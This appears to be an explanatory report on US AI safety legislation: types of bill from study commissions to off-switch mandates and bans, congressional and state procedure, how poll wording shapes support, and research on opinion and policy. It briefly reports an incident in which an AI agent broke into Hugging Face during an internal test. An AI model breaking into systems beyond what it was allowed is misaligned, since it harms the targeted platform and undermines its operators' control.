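# Public opinion and the passage of AI safety legislation

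## Kinds of AI safety bill and the steps to becoming law

AI safety legislation covers bills and laws meant to prevent severe harm from powerful artificial intelligence, such as a weapon of mass destruction built with a model's help or a system that its operators can no longer control. It is narrower than AI law in general, most of which concerns privacy, bias, deepfakes and chatbots. The bills usually apply only to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, and identify them by computing power, training cost or revenue. In the United States, both Congress and the state legislatures can pass such laws, and California and New York did so in 2025. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that in early December 2026 members of Congress had many proposals but no consensus on which could make it into a final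 law.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of likely voters, found that 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch and 6% disagreed. Despite this support, no federal law requires one, as Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, noted in July when they proposed such a law (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It was still a proposal in December. To understand why, it helps to know what kind of law an off-switch requirement would be.

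### A scale of strictness

Strictness here means how much a bill compels a developer to do. From lightest to heaviest, the main kinds of AI safety bill run roughly like this:

1. Study commission. A public body examines the question, and developers need do nothing. Virginia's HB 797, which the law firm Steptoe lists as enacted in its *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), appears from its title to hand the subject of independent AI verifiers to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science.
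2. Published safety framework. The developer must write down how it manages catastrophic risk and show the document to outsiders, as California's SB 53 of 2025 requires.
3. Incident reporting. The developer must tell the authorities when something goes dangerously wrong. New York's RAISE Act includes this duty.
4. Independent audit. Someone from outside checks whether the developer follows its own safety plan. Michigan's HB 4668 would make developers hire such an auditor.
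5. Liability. The developer pays for harm that its system causes. A Maryland bill would apply this to design defects and failures to warn.
6. Duty to keep a shutdown capability. The developer must be able to stop its system at any time. This is the core of Lieu and Moran's bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives.
7. Government power to order a shutdown. An official, and not the company, decides that the work stops. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
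8. Pause or ban. The law forbids the development itself, without waiting for an incident. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose this for systems beyond human ability in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

The descriptions of the California, New York, Michigan and Maryland measures come from Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*.

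The order is only approximate. Liability is hard to place because it requires nothing in advance, yet one lost lawsuit could cost a company more than years of audits. The Maryland bill is also broader than the others, since it would extend ordinary product-liability rules to AI systems and is not limited to catastrophes.

One bill can also contain several kinds of duty. H.R. 9917 would require companies to report a serious incident within 15 days, keep the ability to cut off users or shut the system down, and do either if the Department of Homeland Security ordered it. Its drafters treated the emergency orders as the weightiest part, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for violating them, compared with up to $2 million a day for most violations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the Sanders and Casar bill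 combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced systems. Work on those systems could resume under a new federal department's rules, but they would need the department's approval before deployment.

The press uses "kill switch" both for a company's duty to keep a switch and for a government's power to order its use. "Shutdown mandate" covers both here, but they are different laws. The AI Policy Institute notes that its question specified no mechanism, yet Lieu's office cited the result as support for "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". The 86% agreement that a switch should exist is decent evidence of support for the company's duty, but weaker evidence that people want a cabinet secretary to have the power to order a shutdown.

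A strict bill can also have a narrow reach. H.R. 9917 would apply only where the computing power used to develop a system cost more than $100 million and the company earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. It would also exclude incidents during structured testing. In July 2026, an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The sponsors cite this breach as a reason for the bill, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered it, because it began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

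A federal bill's effect also depends on preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Congress can set a floor, which leaves states free to demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act leans towards a ceiling, because states could add no "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. In November one of its two lead sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep the more protective state laws. A ceiling could leave developers in some states with fewer duties than they would otherwise have had, even if the federal bill is fairly high on the scale.

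### Through Congress

A bill begins when a member of either chamber introduces it. The chamber then refers it to a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing and whether it gets a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never leave committee, and a bill can stall there without any member voting against it. H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, four months after its introduction. Broadband Breakfast mentions two other AI bills that were still in committee and had not had a markup. One was a package of over 20 earlier proposals, and the other was a whistleblower bill that had been in committee since May 2025.

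Political scientists use the term "veto point" for a stage at which a person or group can stop a bill. One is the committee stage, where the chair can stop it. Another is scheduling, where the majority party's leaders choose which committee-approved bills reach the floor. House members can bypass both with a discharge petition, but it needs 218 signatures, a majority of the whole House, and seldom gets them. On the House floor, a bill normally needs a simple majority to pass. Leaders can also use a faster procedure, suspension of the rules, which limits debate and requires a two-thirds vote.

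Passing a bill is harder in the Senate. It sets no general limit on debate, so opponents can filibuster, keeping a bill from a final vote indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Filibusters now rarely involve long speeches, because when the majority leader knows a bill lacks 60 votes, he usually spends the floor time on something else. Budget bills are an exception and can pass by simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. But Senate rules keep out provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and would very probably exclude a duty to maintain an off switch.

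The Senate can also pass a bill within minutes by unanimous consent, provided no senator objects. Any senator can block this route, and can do so quietly by telling the party leader in advance that they intend to object. A mild bill that no senator strongly opposes can therefore pass quickly, while a bill with one determined opponent has to compete for days of floor time and may also need 60 votes.

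Both chambers must then pass identical text. One can accept the other's version, they can trade amendments, or a conference committee of members from both can write a compromise for each chamber to vote on, though the chambers may still fail to agree.

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. If he does neither, it becomes law without his signature, unless Congress has adjourned and he cannot return it, in which case it fails (a pocket veto). Congress can override an ordinary veto with two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. Vetoes may matter a good deal in 2027. Before the November 2026 elections, President Trump said that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*), and they lost it in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*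 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the incoming Democratic majorities as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If every Democrat backed a bill and every member voted, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and eleven Republican senators and around thirty House Republicans to override a veto.

A bill must complete all of these steps within a single two-year Congress, or it lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts over. H.R. 9917 will lapse on 3 January 2027 if it has not become law. Lieu wants a vote during the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the seating of the new Congress.

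A bill also may not bind companies as soon as the president signs it. H.R. 9917 would instruct the Department of Homeland Security to write rules within 90 days, and companies would have to keep a shutdown capability only once those rules existed.

### Through a state legislature

A bill in a typical state follows a similar path: introduction, committee, floor, a second chamber (except in Nebraska, which has only one), agreement on a single text, and a governor who can sign or veto it. Most states have no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote hurdle, so a majority party can usually pass the bills it wants. But there are other obstacles. Many legislatures meet for only a few months a year, and bills that cost money often go through a second, fiscal committee. In California, the appropriations committees put many such bills on the suspense file, then announce in a single hearing which ones will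 go forward, and the rest stop there without a roll call.

A governor can often bargain over a bill as well as sign or veto it. In New York, the governor can agree to sign a bill in return for a chapter amendment, a second law that changes the first. According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, the governor signed the RAISE Act on the condition that such an amendment would make it nearly identical to California's law.

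Few state AI bills reach a governor's desk. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025, up from 86 in 2023. Steptoe tracks selected AI bills in five of the most active states. By early August 2026, it listed dozens of failed bills and four enacted measures, two of which were the RAISE Act and its amendment. The count was not final because California was still in session.

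Much of that failure leaves no trace in the voting record, in the states or in Congress:

| Stage | Who can stop the bill | Is there a recorded vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | The chair, by not scheduling it | No |
| Floor schedule | The majority's leaders | No |
| Unanimous consent (US Senate) | Any one senator | No |
| Ending a filibuster (US Senate) | 41 senators | Only if the leader calls the vote |
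| Agreement between chambers | Either chamber | Often not |
| Signature | President or governor | No, though a veto is public |
| Override | Just over a third of those voting in either chamber of Congress; the share varies by state | Only if leaders bring it up |
| End of the Congress or session | Nobody needs to act | No |

A legislator can therefore publicly support the idea of an off switch for years without ever having to vote on it. Voters may be unable to find out who stopped the bill, and a researcher who counts only roll-call votes will miss most of what happened.

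### What "public support" can mean

A poll result like 86% to 6% measures which side people take (direction) but not how strongly they hold the view (intensity). One question in the AI Policy Institute survey measured both: 56% of respondents were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, made up of 34% who were "mostly" concerned and 22% who were "somewhat" concerned.

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, and pollsters can easily confuse it with how important people say an issue is on its own. In an AP-NORC poll from the autumn of 2026, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But the respondents rated each goal separately, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about as many said the same of protecting the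 workforce, while most also gave high ratings to economic growth and to limiting environmental harm. These ratings don't show which issue would decide someone's vote. An NBC exit poll from November comes closer to measuring salience, because more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. Even so, a voter who objected only to a nearby data center could have said yes.

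For a legislator the difference is practical. An opinion that almost everyone holds and almost nobody votes on costs little to ignore.

The match between opinion and law can be tested in two ways. Congruence means that a law matches what the majority wants. Responsiveness means that policy moves when opinion moves, or that legislatures are more likely to adopt a measure where its support is higher. A legislature can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose a legislature considers 200 proposals, half with 55% support and half with 85%, and enacts 10 of the less popular hundred and 30 of the more popular hundred. It is responsive, since the more popular proposals were three times as likely to pass, but the majority did not get the law it wanted in 160 of the 200 cases. A legislature that never acts is unresponsive, but it is congruent on every question where most people like the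 existing law.

If the poll is even roughly accurate, federal law on the off switch differs from what the majority wants. One bill is enough to show this lack of congruence, but judging whether Congress is unresponsive requires comparing many proposals, or the same proposal over many years.

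## What polls find and how far the answers depend on the question

Polls with different methods and sponsors find that about two-thirds of Americans want more AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults a similar question. Two-thirds said that the federal government was not doing enough, and 22% said that it was doing about the right amount, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less.

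"More regulation" could mean anything from a label on chatbots to a ban on new models, but legislators have to vote on specific measures. Pollsters asked many of their questions about such measures in September, when the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of adults said they had followed that news, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Support may have been somewhat higher in those weeks than it would be in a month with less AI news.

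### From safety standards to a pause

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. When the same respondents chose among four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Some people who chose slowing down would probably have accepted a stop if Quinnipiac had offered nothing in between, but the result is hard to read as majority support for a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concluded from its own September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

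A pause gets more support when a poll offers only one alternative. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. According to *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, from the Romanian news site Digi24, the poll offered two positions: that AI is already good enough, so development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because it would bring significant benefits. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 48% favored a pause, 31% favored continuing and 22% didn't know.

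The table below lists the main questions from mild to strict. The October Reuters/Ipsos figures come from CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The June figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the wording of every question in the survey that produced the 86% off-switch result.

| Proposal | Poll | Form of the question | For | Against |
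|---|---|---|---|---|
| More regulation | Navigator Research, October | More or less regulation | 66% | 12% |
| Stricter regulation | Reuters/Ipsos in CNA, 3,526 registered voters, to 5 October | Support for stricter federal rules | 80% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans | Not given |
| Independent safety standards | Quinnipiac University Poll, adults, September | Support or oppose, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% | 9% |
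| Mandatory safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June | Support or oppose, after one argument from each side | 71% | 13% |
| Guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute, same survey | Agree or disagree | 86% | 6% |
| Slower development | Reuters/Ipsos in The Straits Times, 1,277 adults, to 20 September | Good thing or bad thing | 55% | 13% |
| Slower development | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | One of four options | 47% | |
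| Stop until safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | One of four options | 30% | |
| Pause | Politico/Public First in The Blaze, 2,064 adults, 13–15 September | Pause or continue | 48% | 31% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful systems | AI Policy Institute, June | Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful systems | AI Policy Institute, June | Ban or mandatory safeguards | 21% | 66% |

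Support mostly falls as the proposals get stricter, from standards and tests to slowing down and then to a pause. The off switch is an exception, because it is fairly strict but has as much support as safety standards. The ban is also unusual, because the same survey has figures of both 63% and 21% for it.

Slowing down is also hard to classify as a policy, because it is an outcome that a legislature would have to bring about through something like licensing or a cap on computing power. A person who wants a slower pace may dislike every available way of getting there. Results vary even on the simpler question of whether AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC found in September that 64% of adults thought so, as the Los Angeles Times reported. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) covered a poll that month in which only half of voters did. An Economist/YouGov poll covered by TechRadar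 found 71%.

### How a ban can win one choice and lose the next

The AI Policy Institute asked respondents to compare three approaches, two at a time. "No regulation" would hold users solely responsible for illegal activity and place no new rules on developers. "Regulatory guardrails" would require developers to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. The "ban" would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research showed they would be safe. Respondents preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8% and to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

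These answers don't contradict one another. Most people can like guardrails best and still prefer a ban to having no rules. The institute didn't ask anyone to rank all three, but if each person's answers were consistent, and if everyone who put one extreme first put the other last, the electorate would look roughly like this:

| First choice | Second choice | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Guardrails | 21% |
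| Guardrails | Ban | 42% |
| Guardrails | No regulation | 9% |
| No regulation | Guardrails | 8% |
| Can't choose between a ban and no regulation | | 20% |

The first two groups add up to the 63% who chose the ban over no regulation. When guardrails are available, the 42% leave the ban and only the 21% remain. (The other two results also fit, if about a third of the undecided group picks guardrails whenever it is on offer.)

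So supporters of a ban can correctly cite 63% and opponents 21%. The 63% would be the better guide if no milder bill could pass. But there were plenty of milder bills in 2026, so the 21% better reflects the real choice.

The survey found the same pattern with data centers. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred to keep new data centers out of their community. When the alternative came with AI guardrails, 38% still preferred to keep them out and 47% accepted the data center.

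The wording of the three pairings slightly favors guardrails. It says guardrails would address extreme risks, including bioweapons and systems that evade human control, and mentions no drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute wrote in its account of the survey that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording of the three pairings describes each option without giving an objection to any of them. I expect a fair objection would reduce the 78%, but it would have to be unusually persuasive to reverse a 70-point lead.

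### The off-switch question

The institute's off-switch question was a single statement: "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Respondents could agree, disagree or say they weren't sure. Questions in this form suffer from agreement bias, in which some people agree with whatever statement they read because they are polite, tired or in a hurry. A pollster can measure the bias by giving half the sample the opposite statement, but the institute didn't do this.

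Agreement bias alone is very unlikely to have created the majority. Even if 20 of every 100 respondents would have agreed with anything, 66 of the other 80 (83%) still agreed.

The lack of a counterargument is a bigger problem. An off switch sounds like something every machine should have, and the statement includes nothing about the possible expense, accidental shutdowns or the risk of cutting off a hospital that relies on the system. Eight other questions in the survey gave one argument from supporters and one from critics before asking for an opinion. Support on those questions ranged from 55%, for working with other countries on shared safety standards, to 71%, for mandatory safety tests. Agreement with the three agree-or-disagree statements on human control ranged from 82% to 86%. The proposals differ, so the counterarguments may not explain the whole gap, but support for an off switch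 would probably have been well below 86% if the question had included the critics' case.

In the same survey, 82% also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, but only 21% chose a ban on more powerful systems, pending proof of safety, when guardrails were the alternative. Some people may have answered differently because "smarter than humans" is a higher bar than "more powerful than today's". Others probably agreed with a principle that sounded sensible, then chose a milder option when it was offered.

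The questionnaire also had no questions about government-ordered shutdowns, such as how often they might be justified or who should pay for the interruption.

### Opinions that shift with the answer choices

Many people haven't thought much about these questions, and their answers depend on the choices offered. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, nearly a third of adults weren't sure whether slowing AI down would be good or bad, or gave no answer. Among the AI Policy Institute's respondents, only 9% were unsure about the off switch, but 19% couldn't choose between a ban and no regulation.

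A checklist produces much lower numbers than a yes-or-no question. In June 2026, the survey company Verasight showed adults a list of AI policies and asked them to tick all those they would ask policymakers to adopt. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that 39.9% ticked the most popular policy, a tax that would fund a dividend, and only 8.7% chose doing nothing. People who would say yes to a policy if asked directly may not bother to tick it, so a checklist probably understates support, whereas an agree-or-disagree statement overstates it.

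Response scales can also make polls look further apart than they are. Quinnipiac found 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, while ABC, the Post and Ipsos found only 33% who saw a high risk of human extinction. Politico's poll helps reconcile these results. In it, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. All three groups add up to 63%, and the first two add up to 37%, close to the ABC result. About a third of Americans seem seriously worried about extinction, and roughly another third seem worried to some degree.

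### Online panels

The institute recruited its respondents from opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. These members may differ from other people in ways that weighting by age or education can't correct. The institute's margin of error of 4.2 points covers only chance variation in who gets sampled, and is calculated as if the sample were random. The institute reports that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 with similar results, but YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so the comparison can't reveal a problem that both share.

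Polls that start from a random sample are a better check, and they show that the broad majority for caution is not a product of opt-in panels. The ABC, Post and Ipsos poll and the Annenberg Public Policy Center poll, whose panel is described in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), both found about two-thirds in favor of more government action. Fox News drew 1,001 registered voters at random from a national voter file in December 2025, and interviewers spoke to about three-quarters of them by telephone. *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 8 in 10 of those voters wanted a careful approach to AI and 2 in 10 wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

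Polls disagree about whether young people are more worried about AI than older people. In the institute's survey, concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC found the opposite, with people under 30 more concerned than people over 60. In a poll by ABC, the Post and Ipsos, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Differences in wording may partly explain the disagreement. The institute asked whether people were more excited or more concerned, and a young person can think AI is bad for society and still be excited about it. But careless answers are also a known problem among young members of opt-in panels, and could have obscured their views. The institute's age differences are weak evidence until someone repeats the question with a random sample.

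### Sponsors and the rival polls on SB 1047

Most advocacy groups don't need to falsify anything to get a helpful number, because they write the questions. California's SB 1047 is the best-known example in AI policy. The 2024 bill would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic risks and keep a way to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Over the summer, voters had heard two very different descriptions of it from pollsters:

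| | AI Policy Institute | California Chamber of Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Favored the bill | Opposed the bill |
| Description | Developers of advanced AI would have to run safety tests, and would be liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions | A new state agency would determine how companies could develop AI models, and small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out its orders |
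| Consequences mentioned | Catastrophic harm from a model | Companies leaving California and taking jobs with them |
| Support | 59% | 28% |
| Opposition | 20% | 46% |

The Chamber's description was less accurate, because the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and small startups don't build those. The institute's description was closer to the bill's text, but few people would defend a company that skips "appropriate" precautions before a catastrophe. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so they were judging the description. The 31-point difference in support for the same bill is a reason to be cautious about any single sponsored poll.

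The AI Policy Institute has a clear interest in the subject. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) described it as favoring a cautious approach to AI. The institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports polls in ten House districts and eight states, a choice of places that suggests the intended audience is candidates. However, the institute publishes the full wording of its questions, so outsiders can find the faults in them. It also published the finding that 21% supported a ban, which doesn't help anyone campaigning for one.

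Pollsters can also influence answers through the order of their questions. In September 2025, the progressive group Demand Progress commissioned a survey that asked whether AI companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before release. In the results, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), that question comes right after one on whether AI could soon be used to develop weapons of mass destruction or blackmail users, to which 63% of adults said yes. If respondents saw the questions in that order, most of them had just agreed that AI could soon be used in these ways when they were asked about proof of safety.

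Poll questions about pausing AI development tend to have the most favorable wording. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause since 2023, found that just under two-thirds of adults favored an immediate pause until safety is proven. Support was 48% in a Politico poll that also mentioned the benefits of continuing, and 30% in a Quinnipiac poll that also offered slowing down as an option. The surveys are up to a year apart, but the alternatives offered probably explain more of the difference than the dates do.

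### When safety has a price

The 86% support for safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll reveals little about what respondents would give up to get them. The question included the words "even if it slows down AI development", but 77% of the same respondents wanted AI companies to slow down or stop anyway, so they would have seen a slowdown as a benefit.

Competition with other countries is a more realistic trade-off, and respondents usually favor safety. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. The Fox News poll, which had a different method and sponsor, found a similar split of 8 in 10 to 2 in 10. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults considered competing with China highly important for AI policy, while about 8 in 10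 said the same of human control.

The China argument still has some effect. Among the AI Policy Institute's eight questions that gave arguments on both sides, the weakest result was for international safety standards, at 55% to 26%. Only that question included critics' warning that China would carry on without restrictions while the United States held back. Republicans supported the standards by 49% to 33%. In Politico's poll, nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries on AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report.

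None of these questions mentions a drawback of safety rules that respondents would notice in their own lives, such as slower medical research or more expensive products. Opponents of a strict bill would bring up such drawbacks, and the polls give little idea of how voters would react.

### Differences between the parties

The AI Policy Institute called partisan differences "negligible", and on some questions they were small. On the off switch, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed, and 72% of each party supported mandatory safety tests. The institute also wrote that the widest partisan gap in its study was 11 points, on export controls, but its figures show wider gaps on five other policy questions. The largest was 17 points, with 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans choosing a ban over no regulation.

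Other pollsters generally find larger differences:

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (ABC/Post/Ipsos in The Pulse of NH) | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| Support stricter regulation (Reuters/Ipsos in CNA) | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Want more regulation (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Pause development (Politico in The Blaze, by 2024 vote) | 58% | 44% | 14 |

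Some of the gap between the parties may arise because saying the government is not doing enough means criticizing the Trump administration, which many Republicans are reluctant to do. But when the AI Policy Institute told respondents that the federal government was already working with AI companies on national-security testing, 65% of Republicans supported the tests, compared with 56% of Democrats. A question's wording can therefore change which party appears more supportive of AI safety measures.

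Most Republicans favor more regulation in all of these polls, so a Republican legislator who votes for an AI safety bill isn't defying the party's voters. But Trump's 2024 voters split 44% to 40% on a pause, a lead small enough for a legislator to ignore.

### Who should make the rules

People who want AI regulated disagree about who should do it. In the December Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters wanted a careful approach to AI, but only 24% of voters wanted Congress to oversee it. Another 28% preferred the tech industry, 26% state governments and 11% the president. About 1 in 10 wanted no regulation.

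Government does better when respondents have fewer choices. The AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Navigator found the most trust in independent experts outside government and industry. Quinnipiac's popular proposal was also for "independent" standards, without naming who would set them. Trust in politicians is low. When asked in the October ABC poll which party they trusted more on AI, 49% of adults said neither.

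A bill has to say which agency will be in charge. H.R. 9917 names the Department of Homeland Security, while the Sanders and Casar bill names a new department. Either choice could lose the support of some people who liked the general idea, and opponents can attack the agency without having to defend an unregulated industry.

### How well the results hold up

There is strong evidence that most people support the milder bills. Polls by different sponsors find majority support for safety standards and mandatory testing, and most respondents still support testing after hearing the arguments against it. A requirement to keep an off switch very probably has majority support too, though the reported 86% is likely an overestimate. Support for a pause ranges from 30% to nearly two-thirds across polls, and support for a ban falls to about a fifth when people can choose safeguards instead. The level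 of support for giving the government power to order a shutdown is still largely a guess.

Opinion has also been fairly stable. In the institute's first poll, which YouGov conducted in July 2023, 62% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI and 21% were more excited. By June 2026 the figures were 56% and 18%. Navigator found a six-point rise in support for more regulation between December 2025 and October 2026. But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that October, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, about the same share as in August 2025, before the Hugging Face breach and the summer's warnings.

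The number of state bills on private-sector AI rose almost sevenfold between 2023 and 2025. A change of a few points in national opinion can't easily account for that increase.

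## What studies of many policy issues find about opinion and law

To measure responsiveness, political scientists collect hundreds of proposals and compare how popular each one was with what the government did about it. Most use some version of an equation that Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, writes as:

Policy = α + β × Preferences + e

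β is responsiveness. α is the starting level, and a low α means that governments do less than people want however popular the proposal is. Everything else that affects the outcome goes into e. If β is large and α is low, popular proposals do much better than unpopular ones, but many of them still fail. Research on the United States mostly finds this combination.

### What happens when opinion changes

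*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) used repeated poll questions to identify 357 significant changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. By a year after each change, policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22%, and not moved in 33%. So when policy did change, it moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often after large shifts in opinion.

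Timing alone can't prove that public opinion caused a policy change, because a war or a recession can shift the views of voters and politicians at the same time. Pollsters also tend to repeat questions about prominent issues, where politicians have more reason to pay attention to public opinion.

Caughey and Warshaw (2018), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, followed US states from 1936 to 2014. States with more liberal publics later adopted more liberal policies, especially on social issues, but the changes were small and took many years to add up to large differences between states. Only a fraction of the effect came from one party replacing the other in office, so much of it probably came from sitting politicians adapting to public opinion. The economist John Matsusaka (2025) recommends Caughey and Warshaw's 2022 book as a starting point for the subject and calls it the most comprehensive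 recent work on responsiveness and congruence.

If AI legislation follows this pattern, states where people worry more about AI will probably end up with stricter laws, but perhaps not for a decade.

### How often laws match the majority

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared public opinion with state law on 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. States with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it, yet state law matched the majority's view only about half the time. Most national polls include too few people from each state to measure opinion there directly, so Lax and Phillips used national polls to estimate the views of different kinds of people, then weighted those estimates by how many such people live in each state.

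State law matched majority opinion about half the time, as coin tosses would on yes-or-no questions. But it was still responsive to public opinion, in that more popular policies were more common.

The match rate also depends on which policies a researcher picks. Matsusaka examined ten prominent issues in all 50 states and found a match in 59% of the 500 cases. Lax and Phillips found that the attention an issue attracted was one of the strongest influences, and that more attention went with better matches.

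Individual legislators side with the majority somewhat more often. In a draft study, Matsusaka (2024) examined 32 state laws that citizens had forced to a referendum, so voters and legislators had voted on the same text. Of 4,094 roll-call votes by legislators, 66% matched the majority in the legislator's district. Using referendum results avoids the problems with poll wording, but the study covers only laws that a legislature had passed, so it leaves out every bill that died in committee.

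### The size of the status quo bias

The political scientist Martin Gilens led a team that collected poll questions about proposed changes in federal policy, and this data is the source of the best-known figures on popular proposals that fail. For 1,779 of these questions from 1981 to 2002, Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, checked whether the proposed change happened within four years of the poll. When about 80% of the public favored a change, it happened about 43% of the time. Bashir (2015) later made further counts from the same data.

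| Support for the change | Happened within four years | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Neither median-income nor affluent Americans in favor | 23% | Bashir |
| Narrow public majority in favor | About 30% | Gilens and Page |
| All 1,779 proposals | 33% | Bashir |
| About 80% of the public in favor | About 43% | Gilens and Page |
| At least 80% of median-income Americans in favor | 47% | Bashir |
| At least 80% of affluent Americans in favor | 52% | Bashir |

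Popularity roughly doubles a proposal's chances, from 23% at the top of the table to around half at the bottom. But people who oppose a change get their way much more often than people who want one. The government left policy alone 77% of the time when neither income group favored a change, but made the change only 47% of the time when at least 80% of median-income Americans favored it. The 30-point difference roughly measures status quo bias, and probably understates it, because the 77% includes proposals that only a narrow majority opposed.

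Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, found a similar bias without using polls. They followed a sample of 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on for four years each. Policy hadn't changed at all on about 60% of them by the end. The side with more money didn't reliably win, partly because rich and poor organizations often worked on the same side. Defending the existing policy predicted success much better than money did.

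The 43% rate gives a benchmark for AI bills. Of ten proposals with 80% support each, about four should become policy within four years (10 × 0.43 = 4.3). If the outcomes were independent, the chance that between three and six succeeded would be about 80%, and the chance that eight or more did would be only 2%. But the outcomes are not independent, because AI bills share committees, sponsors and opponents. Most of them could fail in the same bad year, or several could pass together as part of a larger law.

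At this rate, a bill's failure to pass in its first few months means little. If proposals succeed at a steady pace, a 43% chance of success within four years is equivalent to about 13% within one year, or 6% within five months. In early December 2026, Congress had had H.R. 9917, the off-switch bill, for less than five months, so the bill would probably not have passed yet even if the 86% support for an off switch were exactly right. The four-year window from that June poll runs until June 2030.

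### Whose opinion matters

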